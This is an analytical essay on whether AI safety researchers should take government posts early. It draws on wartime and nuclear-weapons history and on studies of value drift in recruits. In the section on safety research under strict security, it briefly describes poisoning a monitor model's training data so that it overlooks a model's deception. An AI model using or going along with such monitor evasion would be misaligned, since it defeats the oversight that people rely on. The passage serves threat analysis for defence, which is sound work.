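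Most of the scientists who designed the bomb came to the new laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943 or later, after others had chosen its purpose. They still changed how the laboratory was run. Groves had planned a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, and its director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had no strong objection. Many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit did object, and Groves backed down, though he reserved the right to impose military status later (OSTI). Groves also wanted staff to know only what their own jobs required, but Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss problems freely.

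The recruits could bargain because Groves needed them and they had not yet signed up. Alignment researchers might have similar leverage if a government AGI project tried to recruit them, especially if they agreed beforehand on what to ask for, such as the right to halt a training run. A specialist who had already joined the host agency would probably have less leverage, because her managers could reassign her.

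Some recruits benefited from earlier secret work. In notes on his first staff, Oppenheimer reported that three group leaders, including Bacher, were citizens who already had at least a basic clearance. Bacher had spent about two years at the Radiation Laboratory. Oppenheimer also marked the people he considered essential, which suggests that he chose mainly for ability and treated existing clearances as a convenience. Bacher's case still supports a version of early placement, since one secret program prepared him for another. But he had been doing research at the Radiation Laboratory, and he hadn't joined it in order to get into Oppenheimer's project.

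Foreign-born scientists had more trouble getting clearance. Enrico Fermi, an Italian émigré, had worked on chain reactions from the program's early days but got full clearance only in late 1942, according to Restricted Data's *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb* (2012). The Army and Navy balked at clearing people like him, and Bush cited such cases to argue that the uranium work needed its own security system. The project's security chief, John Lansdale, later built a network of officers who bypassed their regular commanders and reported to him. He reported directly to Groves, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This gave the project's leaders control of the office that had been delaying their recruits.

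The project also took in a British mission, whose scientists began arriving at Los Alamos in late 1943. The Americans relied on Britain to vet them, and one, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. His case is the best historical reason for a future project not to take shortcuts in vetting, although it doesn't show that a slower check would have caught him.

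### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos for months before the Army formally cleared him. Groves had picked him despite doubts about his lack of administrative experience. On February 25, 1943, Bush's organization confirmed Oppenheimer's duties as scientific director in a letter that he was allowed to show to people he hoped to recruit. The Nuclear Museum reproduces the letter.

Army security officers would not clear Oppenheimer because he had associated with communists. Groves said in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that the officers had reported they "could not and would not clear him". Groves read the original evidence himself, including reports of interviews, rather than rely on their conclusions, because he thought security officers wouldn't understand the significance of much of what they found in a project of this kind.

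Groves decided that Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk. On July 15, 1943, he gave a verbal order to clear him, and five days later he put it in writing. Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* quotes the written order from Groves's memoirs. Groves directed the district engineer to issue the clearance without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", and added that "He is absolutely essential to the project." Nine days after the written order, Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer’s Travel Guidance*, asked Oppenheimer not to fly, not to drive more than a few miles, and to take a guard when he drove around town.

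The order gave Oppenheimer access, but the officers' file on him remained. When the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb program after the war, Groves wrote to its chairman that he had hired some people whose loyalty he doubted. According to Restricted Data, he apparently didn't mean Oppenheimer, but the letter came up again at Oppenheimer's security hearing.

By the time of that hearing, in 1954, Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies by advising against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. When a lawyer asked Groves whether he would clear Oppenheimer now, Groves replied that under the postwar Atomic Energy Act, he would not. As he read the law, officials had to refuse anyone who might reasonably be a danger, regardless of the person's usefulness or past service. The commission took away Oppenheimer's clearance that year, and the Energy Department annulled the decision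 only in 2022, decades after his death.

Groves's order is strong evidence that a project's head can bring in someone whom the vetting officers reject. It also shows that an unresolved security file can threaten that person for years afterward. A safety specialist who joined an AGI project on a waiver might keep her access while its leaders needed her, then lose it after she objected to their plans. Going through normal vetting years earlier would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance, then revoked it in 1954.

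Szilard's treatment suggests that critics are especially exposed to suspicion. In July 1945, while Szilard was organizing scientists against the use of the bomb on Japan, Groves asked a British official for information about him and complained that Szilard had not cooperated fully on security (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*). Groves may have been honestly worried about leaks, but he was looking for evidence against a man who was also trying to stop him.

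### Bletchley Park's prewar list

Britain's small codebreaking agency, the Government Code and Cypher School, prepared its recruits before the war but called most of them up only when it began. The agency was short of staff in the late 1930s, and its head, Alastair Denniston, recruited from the universities in 1938 and 1939. An essay from the Bletchley Park museum ranks this recruitment among his greatest contributions. One of his helpers, a veteran of naval codebreaking in the First World War, searched the staff and student lists at Oxford and Cambridge for suitable people, according to Churchill College's *Cambridge Alumni for Codebreakers event 2022* (2022).

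Dennis Babbage, a fellow of a Cambridge college, was typical of the people Britain's Government Code and Cypher School wanted. Recruiters asked him to do secret work if war came, and he attended a training session in London while keeping his academic post. He arrived at Bletchley Park, the school's wartime base, in January 1940, four months after war broke out. According to *The Y Service 1939-1945*, which draws on files in the UK National Archives, regular staff had moved to Bletchley in July 1939 and the "War Reserve Staff" had joined them in September.

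The process was less orderly according to the blog Jot101, which summarizes a 1986 article by the historian Ralph Erskine. In this account, Denniston had to find an emergency team of academics in early September because money had been short for years. Both accounts could be partly right. The list and the training plainly existed, but they may have produced fewer people than Denniston needed once the war started.

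Bletchley is the best precedent for a reserve, but it succeeded under conditions that an AI reserve may lack. The start of the war was obvious, so nobody had to decide whether the situation was serious enough to call up the academics. Denniston also had permanent staff and a working organization ready to receive them. He encouraged the most able people to lead regardless of age or seniority, so newcomers could gain influence quickly. An AGI project's managers might bring in reservists just as fast but give them no say in decisions.

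### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid vaccines, is a closer match for AI in that private companies already had most of the technology. When President Trump announced it in May 2020, he chose an outsider as its chief scientific adviser, Moncef Slaoui, who had run the vaccine business of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. An Army general, Gustave Perna, managed operations.

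Gross and Sampat note that the government coordinated the choice of technologies, had companies test several vaccines in parallel and paid for factories before it knew which vaccines would work. Most of the scientists who developed the vaccines stayed with their companies. A directed AI consortium could work in much the same way, led by a senior industry figure alongside a military official. However, the vaccine program offers little evidence on how to vet scientists, because its research was largely unclassified.

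### Who gained from being in place early

These programs are evidence against the claim that technical researchers who arrive late will miss out. The programs' managers wanted skilled people, often learned about them through former teachers and colleagues, and found ways to admit them. An alignment researcher who hopes to work on a project's models may therefore gain more from doing good research and knowing many colleagues than from spending several years in an agency whose staff don't train models.

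The founders are better evidence for early placement, because they decided how American war research would be organized before most scientists had heard of it. Gross and Sampat attribute much of Bush's success to his experience on the aeronautics committee, which gave him a model to copy, and to his relationships in Washington. He couldn't have gained that experience or built those relationships in the three weeks before the first meeting.

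But Bush was unlike the recruits that supporters of early placement have in mind. He led a major research institution and advised the government part-time, and Conant and Compton ran universities. A specialist who joins the Pentagon this year as an analyst won't have comparable standing by 2028. Her closest counterparts in 1940 were the scientists in the armed forces' own laboratories, who did not design the new system. The Naval Research Laboratory had done much of the early American work on radar, but it saw the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush got around it by winning over other Navy offices. Briggs, a career government scientist, did better. He led the uranium work from the start and got its budget tripled, but he lost overall control to Bush.

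A few less prominent people also helped build the institutions. John Victory, the secretary of the aeronautics committee, suggested the NDRC's name and drafted a law to create it in May 1940, before Bush had seen Roosevelt. Irvin Stewart, who had served on the Federal Communications Commission, became the NDRC's executive secretary. Carroll Wilson, formerly Compton's assistant, compiled "the Bible". These men were there because they could turn a leader's idea into a working organization, not because they were famous scientists, and they already worked with the leaders who needed one. A safety specialist who could draft a project's charter might have similar influence, provided she worked for the person who later founded it.

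### Differences between the war and an AGI project

Total war made recruitment much easier than it would be for an AGI project in peacetime. The United States conscripted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in danger, and Gross and Sampat describe a national sense of common purpose. Many AI researchers would instead see a government project as the start of a race they oppose. Wartime scientists could also expect to leave when the war ended. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and most of its staff returned to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

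The war also lasted long enough for scientists who joined late to make a difference. Germany's leaders, however, expected a quick victory, left most academic scientists out of weapons research and drafted thousands into the armed forces. They released several thousand in 1943, which Baxter judges too late to have much effect. If AI systems took over most of a project's research within months, as Harris and Harris expect, safety specialists who joined in its second year might likewise find the important choices already made.

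These histories may also make the American system look better than it was. Bush wrote the foreword to Baxter's book, and Gross and Sampat warn that much of the record comes from participants who had their own views on research policy. The most studied programs are also the ones that succeeded. Participants in a crash program that recruited late and failed would probably have written fewer memoirs.

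The last difference is that AI companies would have much more to bargain with than companies did in the Second World War, since they already have the models, the chips and most of the researchers. No company was ahead of the state in building an atomic bomb, and most of the physicists worked at universities, which were willing to lend them. Companies that did have valuable knowledge still bargained. Several refused the NDRC's first contracts because the government alone would decide who owned their inventions, and the committee rewrote the terms to give contractors the first right to patent them. AI companies might insist on choosing which of their staff joined a project, in which case an alignment researcher's chances of joining could depend more on her employer than on her security clearance.

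## How much mid-level officials can change inside classified programs

The people who helped Vannevar Bush set up wartime research already worked with him or his colleagues. Most safety specialists who enter government early would work further from the top, in programs that other people had created and given a purpose. They would be staff scientists who run tests, program managers who control budgets and schedules, or office heads who approve designs. None of them could start or cancel an AGI project, but they might change how its leaders ran it.

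### Sources of influence and their limits

Mid-level officials often prepare the options their superiors choose from. A president who asks how to make a weapon safer will usually see a short list, with a cost and completion date for each option. The staff who draw up the list can leave an option out or make it look expensive. Mid-level officials also help write technical standards. An official who persuades her agency to require a particular test may affect every later design, including some she never sees.

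Superiors also depend on specialists for technical facts. Only a few people can simulate what happens to a warhead in a fire, or interpret a test in which an AI model seems to deceive its examiners. A manager without their training can ignore their warnings but will have trouble proving them wrong.

Staff also tend to outlast appointees. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), an account of weapons safety, security and control, the Sandia engineer William Stevens recalls that his colleagues expected to spend their whole careers on nuclear weapons, while military officers and Pentagon appointees usually moved on quickly. But long service helps less when nobody senior will take up the staff's concerns. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell, reports that the Energy Department's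 top weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. It concludes that the vacancy weakened the department in its dealings with the Pentagon over safety.

Secrecy and rank limit all of these sources of influence. Someone cleared for one compartment may not know that a team in another has found the same fault. The chain of command can also discourage objections. Two groups reviewed each weapon's safety, and the Drell panel noted that an officer from the service that used the weapon always chaired them and that most members usually reported to that service. A member who delayed a missile might therefore damage his career.

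Officials in classified programs can't appeal to the public. They can take a classified complaint to an inspector general or to members of Congress with the right access, but those people may lack the time or expertise to check it.

### Safer nuclear weapons

Bob Peurifoy and his colleagues at Sandia spent almost two decades trying to protect nuclear weapons against accidents. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in North Carolina in 1961, Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but the last two crashes scattered plutonium. Soon after the Greenland crash, the chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee required that any weapon in an accident have no more than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion.

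By 1972, Sandia's engineers had designed an electrical system to meet that limit. It works in three steps:

1. Barriers seal off the parts that set off the weapon from any stray source of electricity, such as lightning or a damaged cable.
2. Power can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a particular code from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a normal flight.
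3. A weak link, such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to fire, fails in a fire before the strong links do.

Tests indicated that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than one in a million. AI testers can't safely multiply failure rates this way, because two monitoring systems built from similar models might miss the same trick.

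Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in September 1973, after about two decades there. After reading the accident reports, he used his own authority to require the new system in every new design. The first bomb with the system entered the stockpile in 1977.

He also wanted to change weapons that the armed forces already had, which required funding and consent from others. Most of Sandia's senior managers opposed him. They argued that a recall would imply the laboratory's earlier work was faulty, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones anyway. In late 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, put the warning in a letter to the general in charge of weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission. The letter, which appears in an appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*, infuriated officials in Washington, partly because they could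 no longer claim that nobody had told them.

For the next 15 years, Peurifoy's colleagues showed burned circuit boards to visitors and officials, more than 5,000 people by one engineer's estimate. Many listeners agreed there was a problem, but the Pentagon kept spending its money on new weapons. A presidential task group reported in 1985 that engineers had known how to improve the stockpile since 1973, and called it "distressing" that modifications hadn't begun until 1984.

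The engineers worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while waiting on alert. A fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash on a nearby runway, might have spread plutonium or even caused a nuclear explosion. In 1988, Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer with White House experience, to lead a federal review. The following spring, Peurifoy got half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who happened to be visiting the laboratory. Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. Peurifoy also became an important source for articles in the *Washington Post*. In June 1990, after the articles appeared, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers.

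The Drell panel reported that December, too late to have caused Cheney's decision. It mainly gave the engineers' case the authority of eminent outsiders chosen by Congress. The panel found that only 52 percent of the stockpile would have the new electrical system by about the time of the report, 18 years after the system was invented. It recommended installing the system in all the rest and saw no technical reason for delay. It also wanted people who challenged a design to have direct access to the secretaries of defense and energy, and those who claimed that a weapon was safe to bear the burden of proof.

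The Los Alamos Study Group's 1995 assessment, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, concluded that retiring older weapons had largely dealt with the panel's concerns. In 2005, Sandia National Laboratories was still testing the Minuteman III missile with a warhead that had the recommended safety features.

Nobody can say how much of this change Peurifoy caused. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Tribute to Robert L. Peurifoy* calls him "the driving force" behind many improvements, and former colleagues agree, but they were his friends or allies. The Cold War was also ending, so the military needed fewer weapons ready to fly. And starting in about 1987, new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were more dangerous than their designers believed. His clearest individual achievement was probably the rule for new designs, because he imposed it himself years before these events.

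### Locks on nuclear weapons

The campaign for locks on nuclear weapons moved faster. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed such locks. Fred Iklé worked at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, so he had no authority over any weapon. His memorandum was part of a wider discussion, and the locks might have come about without it.

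Congress gave the idea political backing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons program, worried about American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. After reading a committee report, President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons there, and Sandia's engineers rushed to develop coded locks. They showed Congress a prototype in the spring of 1961.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted the locks. According to a history reprinted by OpEdNews, they said the existing arrangements for guarding and controlling the weapons were satisfactory and argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. The locks' backers chose the name "permissive action link" because it sounded less restrictive.

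Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, addressed the military's objections in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, printed with the president's order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He wrote that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. Commanders could also choose who held the combination, and in an emergency they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then use it as quickly as before.

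At Wiesner's request, the Atomic Energy Commission had estimated the cost and completion date of five programs. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert, and would cost about $3 million. The largest covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, and would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. On June 6, Kennedy chose the largest.

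The engineers had hardware ready when the president wanted it, so he only had to decide on the policy and a modest sum of money. But the flexibility that made the locks acceptable also limited the protection they gave. If the officer beside the weapon kept the combination, the lock would do little to stop him from misusing the weapon. Wiesner also admitted that the locks might not stop a foreign army from using a captured weapon. An AI project's leaders might similarly accept a rule for pausing a training run but let the person running it override the pause.

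### ThinThread and Trailblazer

At the NSA, a small team lost a dispute over how to handle the rapid growth of digital communications. By 1999, Bill Binney, Ed Loomis and Kirk Wiebe had built a working prototype called ThinThread, which looked for suspicious patterns in records of who was communicating with whom. It automatically encrypted data about Americans, according to *Thomas Drake*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel. The NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, preferred a much larger program, Trailblazer, which relied on outside companies.

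An analyst at the Cato Institute who sued for the records has written a detailed account that strongly favors the ThinThread team. Diane Roark, who worked for the House intelligence committee, helped steer about $3 million to the project. In April 2000, Hayden warned employees not to take their disagreements to Congress. The team still got a prototype running at one NSA site, but the agency stopped developing the system three weeks before the September 11, 2001 attacks. According to Loomis, managers then put parts of it into a secret warrantless surveillance program and left out the software that protected Americans' privacy. The three men retired that October.

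Hayden gives a different account in his memoir. He says his best technical staff thought ThinThread was elegant but wouldn't work across the whole agency. He also says that in a trial it took months to prepare for a single target and produced too many false alarms, and that the agency's lawyers thought it would handle Americans' data illegally. Outsiders can't settle most of these questions, and the team's claim that ThinThread could have prevented the September 11 attacks is even harder to check.

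Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark complained to the Pentagon's inspector general in September 2002, and auditors later supported much of their complaint. emptywheel (2011) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that couldn't fully exploit the intelligence available. The agency's own inspector general had separately found poor oversight of contractors, according to The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight*.

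The Department of Defense Inspector General finished its audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, only in December 2004, more than three years after ThinThread's defeat, and NSA managers rejected two of its six recommendations outright. The heavily censored public version reports that many interviewees asked to remain anonymous because they feared reprisals.

One of the auditors' main sources, the NSA executive Thomas Drake, later faced charges under the Espionage Act. Most of the charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors, according to *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, a post by the watchdog group POGO. The case collapsed in June 2011, as the left-wing site Daily Kos reported, but other officials could still see that going through official channels might lead to prosecution.

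### What the successful campaigns had in common

Sandia's engineers succeeded when they could make a weapon safer without making it much less effective. The Drell panel called the new electrical system relatively simple and inexpensive. A second safety measure, an explosive that rarely goes off in a fire or crash, had a much larger military drawback. It contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary kind, so a warhead needs more of it and becomes heavier. In 1983, designers left it out of the warhead for the new Trident II missile, 11 years after scientists at Sandia and Los Alamos had recommended it.

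AI safety measures may divide in a similar way. A project's leaders would probably welcome a method that made a model follow instructions more reliably. They would have more reason to resist a three-month pause, because it would slow them down in a race. Specialists may therefore find it easiest to win changes the leaders would eventually have made anyway.

A good technical fix wasn't enough without allies. Peurifoy and the supporters of locks each reached people who could overrule or embarrass the officials blocking them. The ThinThread team's main ally was a congressional staff member, who could find money but couldn't give the NSA orders. The team also asked Hayden to accept a rival to his own program, whereas Peurifoy's devices could go into weapons that the armed forces already wanted.

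An AGI project's staff might have trouble finding similar help. If the president told only a few members of Congress about the project, a specialist might never meet one of them. She could improve her chances by getting to know officials with oversight duties before the project began, while she could still talk to them openly about AI in general.

Time was the other requirement. The dates below come from the official reports and orders on each change.

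| Change | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on weapons assigned to NATO | Iklé's proposal, October 1958 | Presidential order, June 1962 | 3 years 8 months |
| Safer electrical system in new weapons | Design, 1972 | First bomb in the stockpile, 1977 | About 5 years |
| Improvements to existing weapons | Methods identified, 1973 | First modifications, 1984 | About 11 years |
| Removal of the SRAM-A from alert | First warnings, 1974 | Cheney's decision, June 1990 | About 16 years |
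| Safer electrical system in just over half the stockpile | Design, 1972 | About 1990 | About 18 years |

An AGI project probably wouldn't leave time for even the shortest of these periods. If it moved as fast as Aschenbrenner expects and a specialist first raised a problem after it began, its leaders might make the key decision before she could give a second briefing.

The comparison may be too pessimistic, because AI developers replace their models much faster than armies replace warheads. Peurifoy got his system into new designs in about a third of the time it took to get it into half the stockpile. A specialist who wrote a test for new models might see it applied to every model in use within a year or two.

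Officials can also act quickly when they are convinced of a danger. The Drell panel praised the rapid modification of some nuclear artillery shells after experts discovered a serious fault. An AI tester with equally clear evidence might get a quick response too, but signs that a model is dangerous are likely to be more ambiguous than a calculation about a shell.

Specialists could also do the years of persuasion before the project begins. Sandia's engineers had their evidence ready when Glenn visited, and other engineers had a working lock when Kennedy asked for one. If a specialist spent two years developing a test and teaching colleagues to trust it, a new project might adopt it in its first month. This is a good reason to enter early, but a researcher at a company or university could develop the test too. An insider's advantage would be knowing what the agency needed and whom to persuade.

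### Safety research under strict security

The security rules that make a cleared specialist valuable could also make her research much slower. RAND has described a level of protection that would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable foreign cyber agencies. A government project would have strong reasons to aim for that level, although AI companies are probably years from reaching it and some of the equipment it calls for doesn't exist yet.

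Safety research might suffer more than other work because alignment researchers have no general theory for predicting how a new model will behave, so they learn mostly by experimenting on the most capable model available. They change its training, look for ways around its safeguards, and test whether another system can catch it misbehaving. Many people need broad access to the model for this work, and every extra person or experiment gives a spy another opportunity.

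An alignment researcher in such a project might face several kinds of delay:

- She would wait for permission to run an experiment or install a program, and a false alarm could lock her out of her own workspace.
- She might not be allowed to take large amounts of data out of the secure network. Studies of a model's internal workings would suffer most, since their results could reveal something about its weights.
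- She could discuss her ideas with fewer people and might never see another team's results, even if they solved her problem.
- She might not be able to use the newest model as a research assistant until somebody had established that it was trustworthy.

Nobody seems to have measured how much such rules slow research overall. The slowdown would grow as AI systems took over more of the research, because losing access to the newest model would then be like losing most of the staff.

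Weak security would also endanger safety work. If a project used one AI system to monitor another for signs of deception, a foreign agent could secretly alter the monitor's training data to teach it to ignore those signs. The agent would need to get only a small amount of data in, which is easier than smuggling out the very large model weights. Such an attack might be easiest if the project had set up few checks because it believed its model was already aligned.

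A specialist inside the project could probably make security rules hinder safety research less without weakening security much. She might persuade managers to give safety researchers their own computing power inside the secure network, or to set a deadline for deciding on their requests. Oppenheimer won a similar concession with his weekly meetings at Los Alamos, but he was the laboratory's director. A mid-level official would need a superior who thought the research was worth the risk.

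### The cases that stay secret

These three cases are a poor sample of what mid-level officials do in secret programs. Historians know about them because governments released documents, participants talked to journalists or prosecutors brought charges. An official who quietly persuaded her manager to add a test would probably leave no public record, and neither would one who raised a serious fault and then gave up. Nobody knows which outcome is more common, so the known cases can't show how often such efforts succeed.

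Even the accounts of known cases are incomplete. Stevens wrote classified and unclassified versions of his history, and he explains that he had to leave the outcomes of some contentious events out of the unclassified one. He also took part in the campaign he describes. Peurifoy isn't a typical official. He worked at Sandia for 39 years and ended as a vice president, whereas many specialists who took a post before an AGI project would have been there for two or three years when it began.

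The weapons program's own files might contain more representative evidence about ordinary officials than Peurifoy's career provides. According to Stevens, the rules for safety reviews provided for minority opinions between 1960 and 1975. A researcher with access to the files could count how many of those opinions led to a change and how long it took.

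## Whether recruits keep their aims inside the agencies

Peurifoy worked at Sandia for decades and never stopped pressing for safer weapons. A specialist who joins an agency to make a future AGI project safer might instead undergo value drift, a gradual change in a person's aims. After a few years among people who want the project to succeed, she might come to care more about its success than its safety.

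Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a recruit's aims had changed. Suppose a researcher who has called for a pause in AI development joins the NSA. Three years later, she is helping to plan an AGI project and hasn't publicly objected to it. Her aims may have changed, but several other explanations would also fit.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
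| Selection | She was always more open to a state project than her public statements suggested, which is partly why she applied | Her private views before she joined |
| Socialization | Life in the agency changed what she wants | A change of aims that she can't trace to any new fact |
| Strategic silence | She still wants a pause but is saving her objections for a decision she can influence | Critical internal memos, or a later resignation |
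| Reasonable learning | She wants the same things, but classified evidence changed her mind about how to get them | Agreement from someone who shares her aims and has seen the same evidence |

Only socialization can change a specialist's values, and much of it is harmless, such as learning to write shorter memos. Selection doesn't change anyone, but it could leave a project short of critics if only specialists sympathetic to it apply. A specialist who stays silent for strategic reasons keeps her aims, but her silence does no good if she never finds the right moment to speak.

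### Soldiers before and after service

Psychologists can separate selection from socialization if they test people before they join. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues did this with young German men, who could choose between military service and civilian work (*Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, 2012). Fradera reports that the researchers matched 241 conscripts, who served for nine months, with 628 men who had similar personalities but chose civilian service (*Be all you can be*, 2012).

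Over the next two years both groups became more agreeable, meaning warmer and more considerate, as people usually do in early adulthood. The conscripts' gain was about a third smaller than the civilians' (0.21 of a standard deviation against 0.32). The researchers tested some of the men twice more, and the difference remained five years after training. Other traits changed similarly in both groups. The groups also differed before training, because boys who were less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experiences in high school were more likely to choose the military.

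*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, which used a representative German survey, found a similar pattern of selection but no change in agreeableness in either group. Men who chose military service scored 0.33 of a standard deviation lower on agreeableness than men who chose civilian service, three times the 0.11 difference between the two groups' gains in the matched study. In these German studies, selection seems to explain more of the difference in agreeableness between the groups than service does.

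American research also points to selection. Military personnel are more patriotic and conservative than the average American, as Bachman and colleagues (2000) note in *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997*, but a comparison at one moment can't explain why. For another article, Bachman and colleagues used surveys of more than 100,000 high school seniors and followed over 15,000 of them for a year or two after graduation. Students' plans to serve correlated with enlistment at 0.57 for men and 0.38 for women, which means plans accounted for about a third of the variation in men's enlistment and a seventh in women's. Students who found military work attractive were also more likely to join. Recruits therefore differ from their classmates before they arrive, but these figures don't measure how much service changes them afterward.

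The findings about personality change apply poorly to civilian experts. Most of these recruits had just left school, and they went through basic training meant to replace a civilian identity with a military one. An alignment researcher in her thirties would work in an office and go home in the evening. Becoming less agreeable is also different from changing one's aims, and it might make a specialist readier to object. According to Time, Jackson and colleagues also cautioned that other countries' forces might differ from Germany's.

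The selection effect probably applies more readily to AI safety specialists. 80,000 Hours advises that these jobs suit people who are comfortable with the military. If that is right, specialists who apply are likely to be less opposed to a government project than those who don't, even if the agencies never change anyone's mind.

### Nuclear weapons experts

The nuclear weapons laboratories are a closer comparison, because their scientists are civilians with years of training. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, a former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the people who designed warheads there, and described them in his book *Nuclear Rites*. In a later talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he explains that he had no clearance and could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria, so he relied on interviews. Each scientist he met referred him to others. He also shared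 houses with laboratory employees for two years, attended their churches and joined their sports teams.

Gusterson expected to meet conservative Republicans but found more liberals than conservatives, including people who had protested against the Vietnam War. They had joined for the relaxed workplace, the advanced equipment and the teamwork, and they believed their weapons would prevent wars and never be used. One told him that working on conventional weapons would be immoral because armies use them.

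The laboratory gave its scientists strong reasons to identify with its work. In a review of *Nuclear Rites*, Yee (1998) notes that Gusterson treats the clearance process as a rite of passage and nuclear tests as a ritual that turned newcomers into weapons scientists. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that designers competed for places on the test schedule. Those who won a place might work 70 or 80 hours a week with their teams as the test approached, and they formed close bonds.

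Gusterson's study can't establish that the laboratory changed anyone's aims. He met the scientists after they had joined, had no comparison group, and found most of them through their colleagues. A scientist who opposed the Vietnam War might have believed in nuclear deterrence before joining. But his findings suggest that a recruit's politics poorly predict how she will judge her own project. An AI specialist could keep warning about reckless companies while assuming that her own agency would never lose control of a model.

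Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, gives more direct evidence of change, but only from her own case. She opposed American nuclear policy when she attended a two-week summer workshop for college teachers in 1984. She then spent a year at a university center on defense technology, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students at different stages of their training.

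At first she tried to discuss strategy in ordinary English, but the analysts treated her as ignorant. Once she used their vocabulary they took her seriously, and she enjoyed speaking it. The vocabulary also limited what she could say. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which described a balance of weapons. She could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would kill. One time she got excited about a new strategic argument against using nuclear weapons first, then realized that she had forgotten the moral one. She concluded that learning the language was "a transformative, rather than an additive, process".

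Knowing about this effect may not prevent it. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) recalls reading Cohn as a student. Years later, as a scholar of nuclear strategy, she found herself frustrated with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon. She also became more sympathetic to officials who make decisions about nuclear weapons, which might reflect drift or a fairer view of a difficult job.

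All three scholars worked outside government, so staying outside doesn't fully protect an expert from the agencies' way of thinking. A reservist or think tank analyst who spent much of her time with officials might change in similar ways. But the three scholars could step back and publish what they had noticed, and academia rewarded them for it. An official with a security clearance would have less freedom and less reason to do so.

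### How an agency could change a specialist

Secrecy would reduce the number of people who could tell a specialist she was wrong. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, Gusterson writes that secrecy at Livermore tended to isolate scientists as a privileged elite and build loyalty to the group. The organization also quotes Debra Rosenthal's interviews at Los Alamos and Sandia for a 1990 book. One young weapons designer complained that no outsiders reviewed his group's work, so bad research could go unnoticed. Others said they couldn't list classified projects on a public résumé and that the scientific community eventually lost sight of them. A specialist in that position would have fewer jobs to go to if she wanted to resign.

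Promotion would add pressure, because managers usually reward people who help them meet their goals. If a project's goal was to beat China, a specialist who made a model easier to deploy would probably rise faster than one who kept recommending delay. A recruit might not have to abandon her views to get ahead, but she could start choosing to work on the problems her managers cared about. With each promotion, she would also have more to lose if the project stopped.

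Friendship influences recruits more gently. Cohn liked many of the analysts and found them unusually decent, and Gusterson's views had begun to soften when he debated a Livermore scientist at a high school, according to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*. They may have been learning something true, since getting to know opponents can correct a caricature of them. But friendship can also make a specialist reluctant to write a memo that would embarrass someone she eats lunch with.

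Prepublication review, which people with SCI access must accept even after they leave, limits what a safety specialist can tell the public. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced this duty by letting the government collect the profits from a book about the fall of Saigon that a former CIA officer, Frank Snepp, had published without review. For the purposes of the case, the government had conceded that the book revealed no classified information. A specialist might avoid writing even about unclassified problems if she expected a long review or a dispute.

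These limits may make a specialist's beliefs harder to hold on to by keeping her silent, though they don't change those beliefs directly. When Cohn couldn't express her concerns in the analysts' language, she had trouble keeping them in mind. A specialist who at first kept quiet as a strategy could also lose hold of her objections if she had nobody to discuss them with.

A recruit who learned reasonably from the evidence she saw could still be misled, because the agency would choose much of it. Cohn noticed that analysts planned around what Soviet weapons could do because they couldn't be sure what Soviet leaders intended. She thought they then came to treat the worst case as the expected one. An AI specialist who read daily reports about how China could use superintelligence might likewise become too confident that China was racing to build it.

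### Specialists who kept their judgment

Supporters of early placement can reply that experienced specialists are harder to change than young recruits. An established researcher already has views she can defend, a reputation outside the agency and other jobs she could take. She may also change the office if its managers need her skills.

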